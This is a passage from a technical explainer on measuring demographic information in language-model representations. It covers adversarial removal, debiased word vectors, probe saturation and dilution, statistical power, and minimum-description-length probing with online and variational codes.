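which rewards it for helping the first classifier and hindering the second. If the adversary can do no better than guess, gender seems to have gone.

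The adversary's accuracy did fall to around 50 percent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its vectors. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, yet it recovered every trait better than chance:

| Trait | Main task | Classifier trained directly on the tweets | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
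|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | mention | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Age | mention | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |
| Race | mention | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Race | sentiment | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the gender classifier's advantage over guessing only from 10.1 to 8.5 points, leaving about five sixths of it. Someone who looked only at the adversary's score would have concluded that the vectors held no gender information.

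Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder would have made gender hard to detect only in the tweets it was trained on. They trained and tested fresh classifiers entirely within the encoder's training data, and these still reached 58.1 percent for gender. A likelier explanation is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. The adversary has to keep adjusting to new vectors, whereas a fresh classifier can train on a fixed set for as long as needed.

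Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. An adversary with 8,000 hidden units instead of 300 lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy on gender to 55.4 percent, and five adversaries at once lowered it to 54.1 percent. No method worked best for every trait, and none removed all the information. Elazar and Goldberg therefore advise checking any apparent removal with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data. *BLIND* (2022), a later paper on removing bias, says newer removal methods handle this leakage better than adversarial training.

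The gender scores may still partly reflect memorisation. Only 436 users wrote the roughly 170,000 tweets, so a classifier could learn the habits of individual writers if the same people appear in both the training and the test tweets. That would inflate the 58.5 percent score, but the adversary failed to detect these habits even though it had access to them too.

### "Debiased" word vectors

A test can also miss gender information because it checks only one part of the representation. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from static word vectors, an older kind of representation that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Both methods define a word's bias as its position along the line from "she" to "he", calculated as the dot product of its vector and the difference between the vectors for those two words. The first method,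 Hard-Debiased, sets this position to zero for words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". The second, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can leave out.

By that definition, both methods work very well. But suppose a word's vector had two numbers, one for its position on the he–she line and one for its association with care work. "Nurse" might be $(-0.6, 0.7)$ and "carpenter" $(0.5, -0.6)$. Debiasing changes these to $(0, 0.7)$ and $(0, -0.6)$, so the second number still separates the two words. In the real debiased vectors, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remained close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

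To measure how much gender information remained, Gonen and Goldberg took the 2,500 most male-biased and 2,500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding explicitly gendered words such as "mother". They trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of these words to predict whether each word's original bias was male or female, then tested it on the other 4,000. Accuracy was 88.9 percent on the Hard-Debiased vectors, compared with 98.3 percent before debiasing. It was 96.5 percent on GN-GloVe, compared with 98.7 percent on ordinary vectors trained on the same texts.

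The test words were new, so the classifier could not have succeeded by memorising a word list. In a second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg used no training labels and sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups only by the similarity of their vectors. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words in Hard-Debiased and 85.6 percent in GN-GloVe.

Both experiments used the most strongly biased words in vocabularies of about 26,000 and 48,000, so recovery would probably be less accurate for an average word. They still show that removing one gender direction leaves much of the information in place. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods should not be trusted to make a model gender-neutral. Orgad and colleagues study debiasing methods that change the training data instead, but they consider those methods usable with care.

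### Saturation

Elazar and Goldberg's adversary and the he–she line both missed information that another classifier could find. A score can also be low because most of the texts give no clue to gender, so no classifier could do better. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) calculate the highest possible score in that situation.

They measure performance by AUC, which is the same metric as AUROC in the résumé study. Here, AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random text labelled "woman" above a random text labelled "man", so random guessing gives 0.5.

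In their model, a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts contains a gender marker, as in "She is a doctor". The rest are neutral, as in "The person is a doctor", and their labels are random. The vectors of the marked texts form two clouds, one for each gender. The distance between the centres of the clouds is $s$, measured in standard deviations of the spread within a cloud. The neutral texts form a third cloud halfway between them. The best possible AUC is then

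$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2 P + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,Q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2,$$

where $P = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, $Q = \Phi(s/\sqrt{8})$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The three terms correspond to the possible pairs of texts. With probability $\alpha^2$, both texts contain a marker, and their scores differ by $s$ on average. With probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, exactly one does, and the average difference is $s/2$ because the neutral text's score lies in the middle. With probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, neither does, and the probe ranks half of these pairs correctly by chance.

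When every text has a marker, $\alpha = 1$ and only the first term remains. This term approaches 1 as $s$ grows and exceeds 0.997 when $s$ is 4. For larger $s$, AUC barely differs between models, a problem known as saturation.

Hai and Li probed six models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B) for gender, race, religion and age, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the marker of that attribute. All 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000, yet the estimated separation for gender ranged from 8.3 in Qwen to 18.7 in the largest GPT-2. The perfect scores confirm that the models encode the difference between words such as "man" and "woman", but they can't show which model separates them more.

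The repetitive sentences also exaggerated the separation. When Hai and Li had a language model reword them, the estimated separation for gender in Qwen fell from 8.3 to 2.8, while AUC fell only to 0.984.

### Dilution

Now suppose that 30 percent of the texts contain a marker and that the separation is perfect, so $P$ and $Q$ both equal 1. The best possible AUC is

$$0.3^2 + 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 + \frac{0.7^2}{2} = 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755.$$

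The probe correctly classifies all of the marked texts (30 percent of the total) and half of the neutral ones (35 percent), so its accuracy is 65 percent. This looks like weak evidence of gender information, even though the model in this example represents every marker perfectly.

With 300 texts and $\alpha = 0.3$, Hai and Li measured AUCs for gender between 0.671 and 0.715. The formula gives 0.755 for the best possible probe, and they attribute the shortfall to the limited training data.

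A moderate accuracy score can have more than one explanation. Orgad and colleagues' probe identified gender in scrubbed biographies with 68.8 percent accuracy. Every biography might contain a faint cue, or about 38 percent might contain a decisive cue and the rest none, in which case the probe would guess half of the rest correctly (37.6 + 62.4/2 = 68.8). Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, although the privacy risk to an individual would be very different.

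A more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem. Under the model's assumptions, the formula limits every classifier, including non-linear ones. Hai and Li compared linear and MLP probes in 72 settings, and the MLP's AUC was typically 0.015 lower. With a few hundred texts, the MLP's extra capacity apparently hurt more than it helped.

### Underpowered or unbiased?

A diluted signal is also easy to mistake for no signal at all. If a probe's scores are unrelated to gender, its AUC on a test set still varies around 0.5 by chance. With $n_+$ texts about women and $n_-$ about men, the standard deviation is

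$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}.$$

With 50 texts of each gender, the standard error of the AUC under chance is 0.058, so a one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595.

Suppose only one text in ten contains a marker and the model again separates markers perfectly. The best possible AUC is then 0.01 + 0.18 + 0.405 = 0.595, which equals the threshold, so even a probe that achieves it would fail the test about half the time. An auditor could easily report that the model shows no sign of gender information. With 400 texts instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.548, and the same probe would pass about 95 percent of the time.

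An audit is underpowered if it would often miss an effect of the size it is looking for. To prevent this, Hai and Li recommend estimating the share of texts with a marker and choosing the smallest separation worth detecting before the audit begins. The auditor can then calculate the best possible AUC and check that

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\geq\; (z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})\,\sigma_0.$$

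Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, $\gamma$ is the accepted risk of missing a real effect, and each $z$ is the standard normal value exceeded with the corresponding probability. For risks of 5 and 20 percent, the two values are 1.645 and 0.842. If the condition fails, the test is underpowered, so a weak result does not show that bias is absent. If the condition holds, a weak result is evidence that any separation is smaller than the chosen size, at least for the kind of marker tested.

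The formula for $\sigma_0$ assumes a single held-out test set. Cross-validated scores vary more because the probes share training data. Hai and Li multiply $\sigma_0$ by 1.4 to allow for this, which roughly doubles the number of texts needed.

The weakest assumption is that texts without an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman" carry no information about gender. Hai and Li tested it on 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations, using the stereotypes in WinoBias as labels. A probe they had trained only on explicit markers still ranked these sentences by stereotype, with an AUC between 0.688 and 0.873 depending on the model.

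A probe trained directly on the neutral sentences reached an accuracy of 1.000 in every model. This does not prove that the vectors fully encode the stereotypes, although the researchers take it as proof. Their cross-validation held out combinations of occupation and sentence frame, not whole occupations. If they split the data the same way here, the training data included all 16 occupations with their labels, and the probe could have scored perfectly by memorising them.

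The result for the probe trained on markers doesn't have this weakness, and it shows that the formula doesn't apply everywhere. When Hai and Li made the labels of neutral sentences follow the stereotype more often than chance, AUC levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 as markers became rare, instead of falling to 0.5 as before. The same could happen with real biographies, where most nurses are women. Counting pronouns and names would then understate how much gender information the texts contain.

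## How description length and the compression rate are computed

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors that a language model computed for 1,000 biographies. Alice also has the gender labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better the vectors predict gender, the shorter her message can be. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore use the length of the message to measure how well the vectors encode a property such as gender. They calculate the length with a formula, without sending a message.

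### The cost of a label

Alice and Bob first agree on a code, which assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible outcome. Likely outcomes should get short strings. For four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 work well. None of them is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one ends. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and each length equals $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of the outcome.

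The match follows from Kraft's inequality, under which a code of this kind can have string lengths $\ell$ only if the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all outcomes is at most 1. When each length is $-\log_2 p$, the terms are the probabilities themselves and add up to exactly 1, so Alice cannot shorten one string without lengthening another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the average message is shortest when the code uses the true probabilities. A probe that predicts gender more accurately, with suitable confidence, therefore gives a shorter message.

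With only two genders, each label would need at least one whole bit if Alice encoded it separately. She avoids this by treating the whole list of labels as a single outcome. If a probe gives label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ after seeing vector $x_i$, the probability of the list is the product of these numbers, and the length of the message is

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

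Voita and Titov ignore the rounding up to a whole number of bits, which adds at most one bit to the entire message. The sum is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits, added up over the texts instead of averaged. Multiplying an average loss in natural logarithms by the number of texts and dividing by $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) gives the same sum.

The three probes compared earlier on four texts were equally accurate, but Alice would need 1.8, 3.5 and 6.7 bits to send the labels using them. The third probe makes the message longer, since she could send four labels in four bits without any probe.

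Sending the labels without a probe in this way is the uniform code. It gives all $K$ classes the same probability, $1/K$, and takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. For two genders, that is one bit per label. The compression rate compares the uniform code with the measured codelength $L$:

$$\text{compression rate} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}.$$

A rate of 4 means that the vectors let Alice cut the message to a quarter of its length under the uniform code. If most of the labels are male, a code based on that proportion alone also gives a shorter message than the uniform code, so a rate slightly above 1 is possible without the vectors.

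### The probe has a price too

The formula for $L_p$ assumes that Bob already has Alice's probe. But Alice trained it on the labels, which Bob doesn't have, so she has to send him the probe too. If the probe's size weren't counted, she could train a huge probe to memorise every label, and the description length would be close to zero.

One solution is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights first and the labels second. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, so sending a linear probe on 768-number vectors takes 769 × 32 = 24,608 bits, and sending the MLP probe with 77,001 parameters takes about 2.5 million. The uniform code takes only 1,000 bits, so the two-part code saves nothing with either probe. Blier and Ollivier (2018) make the same point about image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Sending a network with a million weights would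 take about 200 times as many bits as sending the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images uncompressed.

Blier and Ollivier tested ways to reduce the number of bits that a network's weights add to the description length, and Voita and Titov adapted two of them to probes. The online code doesn't send the weights at all, while the variational code sends them only as precisely as necessary.

### The online code

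In the online (or prequential) code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed, so they get exactly the same probe if they train on the same data. They also divide the list of biographies into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.

1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
2. Both of them train a probe on the first block, whose labels they now share.
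3. Alice encodes the labels of the second block with this probe, and Bob decodes them with his identical copy.
4. Both train a new probe on the first two blocks, Alice uses it to encode the third, and they continue until Bob has every label.

The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Anyone who implements the formula from Blier and Ollivier's paper should note that their printed sum starts one block earlier, which would count the first block twice.

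Each probe encodes only labels it has not trained on, so memorising earlier biographies shortens the message only if later ones resemble them.

The exact online code needs a new probe after every label. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead retrain at a few points and make each block of labels between them larger than the last. A model's loss usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so frequent retraining matters most near the start. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1 percent of the data and roughly double the endpoint each time until the eleventh block reaches 100 percent, which requires only ten probes.

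In pseudocode, with `K = 2` for gender:

```
put the n examples in a fixed random order
choose block ends t[1] < t[2] < ... < t[S] = n

bits = t[1] * log2(K)                  # first block: uniform code

for i = 1 to S-1:
    probe = train(examples 1 to t[i])
    for j = t[i]+1 to t[i+1]:
        p = probability that probe gives to the correct label of example j
        bits = bits - log2(p)

rate = n * log2(K) / bits
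```

The pseudocode leaves open several choices that affect the result. Marty and colleagues start every new model from fresh random weights, while Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, continue from the previous model's weights. Both are valid codes, since Bob can do the same as Alice, but they can give different codelengths. Donoway and colleagues point out that shuffling the examples also adds random variation without changing the expected result, and they recommend using the same order for every comparison or averaging over several orders.

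Voita and Titov stop training an ordinary probe when its loss on a separate development set stops improving. Bob can follow this rule only if he also has the development set's labels, so the method treats them as shared and doesn't count them in the message. In principle, this makes the codelength slightly too short, but it affects all representations in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher compares two representations, A and B, of the same 1,000 biographies. The blocks end at biographies 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The table gives the average code length per label in each block and, in the last two columns, the total code length of the block.

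| Block | Labels in block | Probe trained on | A, bits per label | B, bits per label | A, total bits | B, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 30 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 30 | 120 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 60 | 60 |
| **Sum** | 1,000 | | | | **220** | **370** |

The uniform code takes 1,000 bits, so the compression rate is 1,000/220 = 4.55 for A and 1,000/370 = 2.70 for B.

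The first block takes 100 bits for both representations because no probe exists yet. The total therefore cannot fall below 100 bits, which limits the compression rate to 10 with this choice of blocks. The two representations are also equal in the last block, so a researcher who trained one probe on 400 biographies and tested it on the other 600 would measure the same loss for both, 0.10 bits.

The entire 150-bit difference comes from blocks 2 and 3. A probe trained on 100 examples is already fairly good with A but barely better than guessing with B, where even a probe trained on 200 examples needs 0.60 bits per label. Gender is present in both sets of vectors, but it is easier to extract from A.

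The codelength is the area under the learning curve that plots the number of bits needed to encode each label against the number of examples seen so far. The example shows why two curves that end at the same height can have very different areas under them.

### Splitting the codelength

Voita and Titov also divide the online codelength into a data part and a probe part. The data part is the number of bits that would be needed to send the labels if Bob had the final probe from the start, and the probe part is the remainder. Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 biographies would need 0.10 bits per label with either representation. The data part is then 100 bits for both, which leaves 120 bits for the probe with A and 270 bits with B. Marty and colleagues describe the probe part as the area between the learning curve and the final loss, so a simple rule is one that a model learns from few examples.

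The remainder is treated as the part of the message that describes the probe's weights, although every bit encodes a label. The informal argument is that Bob ends up with both the labels and the probe, so the message must somehow contain both. Yang and colleagues recently turned this into a theorem. They assume that the trained model gives the correct labels at least as much probability as someone could assign them knowing only the weights. Under this assumption, the remainder is on average at least as large as the description length of the weights.

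The condition can fail if the model fits its training labels poorly, or if it memorises them so thoroughly that they can almost be read from its weights. Yang and colleagues could not check the condition directly for real networks, but they found that 3 of 99 image classifiers had a negative remainder, which is impossible for a length. All three had learned less than a quarter of their training labels, so the theorem may not cover a gender probe that does little better than guessing.

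The split also depends on which texts the researcher uses for the data part. Yang and colleagues use the training texts, while Donoway and colleagues use new texts and call the remainder excess description length. Suppose a probe eventually memorises 1,000 random gender labels. The online code takes about 1,000 bits, because no probe can predict the next block. On the training texts the final probe's loss is zero, so all 1,000 bits count towards the probe. On new texts its loss is at best one bit per label, so the data part takes up all 1,000 bits and nothing remains for the probe. Yang and colleagues' version therefore measures everything the probe learned, including memorised labels, while Donoway and colleagues' version measures only what also applies to other texts.

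### Three ways to report the same result

Papers report codelength in different forms, so a higher number can mean that gender is easier or harder to extract. Voita and Titov's compression rate rises as gender becomes easier to extract. Orgad and colleagues use this rate, calculated with the online code, as their main measure of intrinsic bias. Blier and Ollivier's "compression ratio" is the inverse of this rate, so representation A would have a ratio of 0.22 and B a ratio of 0.37.

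Other papers report the codelength itself. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for removing gender, race and age from representations. It counts an increase in codelength as a success, because a longer code means the trait is harder to extract. Codelength also grows with the number of texts, so comparing datasets requires the compression rate or the number of bits per label.

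Differences between high compression rates look larger than the differences in bits, because the same saving raises the rate more when the description length is already short. For example, shortening representation A's description length from 220 to 200 bits raises its rate by 0.45, while shortening another representation's from 1,000 to 980 bits raises its rate by only 0.02.

### The variational code

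In the variational code, Alice does send the probe's weights. Some have to be exact for the probe to work, while others can change considerably without affecting its predictions. Voita (2020) explains in the blog post *mdl probes* that Alice can save bits by sending the less certain weights with lower precision.

To put this into a formula, the method replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$, the prior, which describes what weights they expect before seeing any labels. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others. The codelength is

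$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[L_\theta\right],$$

where $L_\theta$ is the cost of the labels, $L_p$, for a probe with weights $\theta$. The second term averages this cost over probes with weights drawn from $\beta$. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the price of the probe. It measures how far training has moved the weights from what Alice and Bob expected:

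$$\text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \beta(\theta) - \log_2 \alpha(\theta)\right].$$

The part with $\alpha$ gives the number of bits needed to send one particular set of weights, and the part with $\beta$ gives the number of bits to subtract. Alice can send any set of weights drawn from $\beta$, so she can let another message she wants to send determine the draw. Once Bob has all the labels, he can repeat her training, reconstruct $\beta$ and recover that message from the weights he received. This "bits-back" argument justifies the subtraction, since those bits carry the other message.

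A single weight illustrates the effect of precision. Let the prior be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\beta$ be a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The price in bits is then

$$\frac{\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2}{2 \ln 2}.$$

A weight of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.1 bits to encode. If the same weight must be ten times more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes 6.4 bits. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior takes no bits.

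Training minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights and the labels, so a weight becomes more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weights. Voita and Titov use a prior under which switched-off neurons take few bits to encode. Training therefore removes any neuron that doesn't save more bits than it adds, and the size of the remaining probe shows how complicated a rule the task required.

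They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo. The probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. On ELMo's lowest layer, training with the real tags left 406 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 neurons. Training with the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task left 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 neurons. Counting the connections to the 45 possible tags, the probe has about 17,000 weights with the real tags and about 127,000 with the random ones. The random tags required roughly seven times as many weights because the probe had to store an arbitrary answer for each word.

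Blier and Ollivier found a similar result when they trained a network on images of handwritten digits. About half of the codelength was used to describe the weights when the labels were correct. With random labels, that part fell to zero and the total codelength approached that of the uniform code. An ordinary network can memorise random labels, but under the variational code, describing the weights needed to do this would take more bits than it saves.

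### Choosing between the two codes

The online code needs only an ordinary probe and several training runs, while the variational code needs a special kind of probe and a choice of prior. A poor choice of prior makes the message longer. In *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, He and Lin (2020) used normal priors with different standard deviations to train networks that generate images of digits. The networks compressed the images well only when the standard deviation was close to 0.1. The extra length matters less as the amount of data grows, so it is a greater concern for a probe trained on a thousand biographies than for one trained on a million words.

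The evidence on whether variational and online codes give similar lengths is mixed. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments on CIFAR-10, the best variational code was 89.0 kilobits long and the best online code 45.3. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo for parts of speech, the online code was only 6 to 13 percent longer than the variational code, and both gave the same ranking of the three layers. They suspect that Blier and Ollivier's particular variational method caused the larger difference. Any valid codelength is an upper bound on the shortest possible one, so the shorter of two is always the better estimate of how far the labels can be compressed.

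### The limit set by mutual information

No code can use information that the vectors don't contain. Let $H(y)$ be the entropy of the labels, which is the average number of bits per label under the best code that ignores the vectors. Let $H(y \mid x)$ be the average under the best code that uses them. If the biographies are independent draws from some population, the expected codelength per label can't be less than $H(y \mid x)$, so

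$$H(y) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{n} \;\leq\; H(y) - H(y \mid x) = I(y; x).$$

The mutual information between labels and vectors is $I(y;x)$. With equal numbers of women and men, $H(y)$ is 1 bit, and a code that reaches the limit has a compression rate of $1/(1 - I)$.

This limit helps distinguish the two sources of moderate accuracy noted earlier, decisive clues in some texts and faint clues in all of them. Suppose the best possible probe is right 70 percent of the time. If 40 percent of the texts contain a decisive clue, only the labels of the other 60 percent need one bit each, which gives an average of 0.60 bits and a rate of 1.67. If the probe instead assigns a probability of 70 percent to its predicted label for every text, the average is 0.88 bits and the rate is 1.13.

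Mutual information limits how high the compression rate can be, but the rate does not measure it directly. If someone encrypted every vector with the same secret key, the mutual information would not change, because each encrypted vector would still correspond to exactly one original. But an ordinary probe would find no pattern, and the rate would be about 1. Voita and Titov therefore treat high mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for good compression. The vectors must also allow a simple rule for predicting the label.

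The same distinction explains how a language model can increase the compression rate. The model computes its vectors from the text, so they can't contain more information about gender than the text does. But the model can arrange this information so that a probe needs fewer examples to find it.

### Rates below 1

A compression rate below 1 means that the message is longer than it would be without a probe. This happens when a probe is too confident. If a probe makes a prediction with 99 percent confidence, encoding the label takes 0.01 bits when the prediction is correct and 6.6 bits when it is wrong. If such a probe is right 80 percent of the time, the average code length is 1.34 bits per label and the compression rate is 0.75. For a rate above 1, the probe would have to be right more than 85 percent of the time.

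The online code is especially prone to this because its first probes train on very few examples and easily overfit. Blier and Ollivier describe a network that needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but had used so many extra bits on the earlier labels that its total codelength took 5,000 images to catch up. They reduced the problem with switching, which lets the code change between several models as the data grows, for instance between copies of one network that stopped training at different times.

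Orgad and colleagues report rates below 1 for gender. On WinoBias, where their probe predicts the stereotype of an occupation and meets new occupations as the data grows, the rates were as follows:

| Version of RoBERTa | Compression rate | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Pretrained | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Fine-tuned for coreference resolution, no debiasing | 1.98 | 0.51 |

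The first two rates, 0.83 and 0.96, mean that the probes did worse than guessing with equal probabilities, because what they learned from earlier occupations made them overconfident about later ones. The difference between these two rates is therefore hard to interpret. Pretrained RoBERTa may well encode these stereotypes in a form that the probe could not learn from so few occupations. By contrast, a probe can reach a rate of 1.98 only by finding something that carries over to new occupations.

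A rate well above 1 is unlikely to occur by chance. There are $2^{1000}$ possible lists of 1,000 gender labels but fewer than $2^{990}$ messages shorter than 990 bits, so a code can assign such a message to fewer than one list in 1,024. If the labels are random, the chance that a code fixed in advance reaches a rate above 1,000/990, or 1.01, is therefore less than 0.1 percent. Blier and Ollivier prove a general version of this result for every possible code, including any neural network.

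Researchers can check their pipeline by shuffling the gender labels among the texts and measuring the compression rate again. The rate should be about 1 or lower if the labels are balanced and no texts are repeated. This check doesn't apply to control tasks, because their random labels can be compressed. A probe that has learned a word's label can predict it in every later sentence.

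## Whether compression is more reliable than accuracy

Voita and Titov proposed codelength because accuracy was poor at distinguishing real labels from random ones and trained networks from untrained ones. The main evidence that codelength does better comes from their experiments, which used ELMo and mostly grammatical labels such as parts of speech. They didn't test gender labels, so applying their conclusions to gender means extrapolating.

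### Real tags and random tags

The first experiment repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a fixed random tag. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The table gives online codelengths in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
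|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags had a longer codelength, 302 kilobits compared with 173. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that ELMo's word vectors encode arbitrary tags better than grammar.

Voita and Titov then tried ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in all but the two smallest versions, which had 50 units per layer. Codelength was longer for the random tags in all ten. Hewitt and Liang's remedy of shrinking the probe therefore works here too, but the researcher has to find the right size first.

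The failure was limited to layer 0. On layers 1 and 2, all ten probes were more accurate on the real tags than on the random ones. The accuracy figures for layer 0 are still correct. That layer gives "love" the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so no probe can always tag it correctly. A random tag depends only on the word, so the vector is enough to determine the tag of every word in the probe's training data. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the best possible solution to a control task is a simple lookup table.

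A probe that has seen enough words can get more of the random tags right, but it has to learn them one word at a time, which takes more data. Accuracy after full training reflects only how many tags the probe gets right, while codelength also reflects how much data it needed to learn them.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

A random seed determines a probe's starting weights, among other things, and should not affect the conclusions. Voita and Titov ran the part-of-speech experiment with five seeds. With one seed, the probe was 97.48 percent accurate on layer 1 and 97.31 percent on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 percent accurate on layer 1 and 97.48 percent on layer 2, which reversed the order of the layers. The second gap, 0.10 percentage points, amounts to 57 of the 56,684 test words.

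The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart with every seed. This makes codelength the more stable measure when several layers are close to the maximum accuracy, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. The ranking of ELMo's layers is harder to check than the result for random tags, which the network cannot have learned, because nobody knows independently whether layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2.

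### Trained and untrained networks

For the second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which they had replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random ones. The copy kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison tests only what the upper layers learned. They probed both networks on seven tasks. Coreference resolution is the closest in form to gender probing because each pair of expressions has one of only two labels.

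Training raised the coreference accuracy of layer 1 from 90.7 to 92.9 percent and shortened the online code from 65 to 51 kilobits. The accuracy gain looks small and the reduction in code length looks large, which is how Voita and Titov generally present their results. Part of this contrast comes from reporting accuracy rather than errors. Errors fell from 9.3 to 7.1 per hundred examples, so the untrained network led to 31 percent more errors and a 27 percent longer code than the trained one.

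The next table makes the same conversion for four of the tasks, all on layer 1.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Extra errors, untrained | Extra codelength, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95% | 53% |
| Types of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 65% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 95.0 | 93.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 31% | 27% |

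Error rates separate the two networks about as clearly as codelength does. The trained network also ranked first by accuracy on all seven tasks, on both layers. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for codelength than the one with random tags, where ranking by accuracy gave the wrong order.

On layer 2, the variational code ranked the trained and untrained networks in the wrong order for coreference. It took more bits for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the untrained one (54.3), although the online code (55 against 65) and the accuracy of the ordinary probe (92.2 against 90.4 percent) were both better for the trained network. The probe that the variational code requires was slightly less accurate on the trained network, so the problem probably lies in how that probe trained. A researcher who used only this code would have concluded that training the network made coreference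 harder to extract.

Codelength also needs to be compared with a baseline from an untrained model. For gender in biographies, Orgad and colleagues measured an online compression rate of 10.12 for pretrained RoBERTa and 5.61 for an untrained version, which is still far above the rate of 1 for guessing.

### How much the choice of code matters

The variational code can be much longer than necessary. Blier and Ollivier trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, whose labels take 199 kilobits under the uniform code. Their best variational code took 22.2 kilobits, and their best online code took 4.1. The compression rates are 9.0 and 48.5 for the same labels.

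Choosing networks by their variational codes also gave worse networks. Those with the shortest variational codes were small, and the best of them classified only about two thirds of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The network with the best online code classified 93.3 percent correctly.

Voita and Titov's two codes were much closer to each other, but the difference between them depended on the network. When they probed layer 1 for types of phrase, the results were as follows:

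| Code | Trained network | Untrained network | Extra length, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 570 kilobits | 1,081 kilobits | 90% |
| Variational | 603 kilobits | 877 kilobits | 45% |

The online code must have been at least 204 kilobits longer than necessary on the untrained network, but it was the shorter of the two codes on the trained network. An online code can therefore exaggerate how much training helped. This matters for measurements of gender information because Orgad and colleagues used the online code for their random baseline too.

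### Does the probe still matter?

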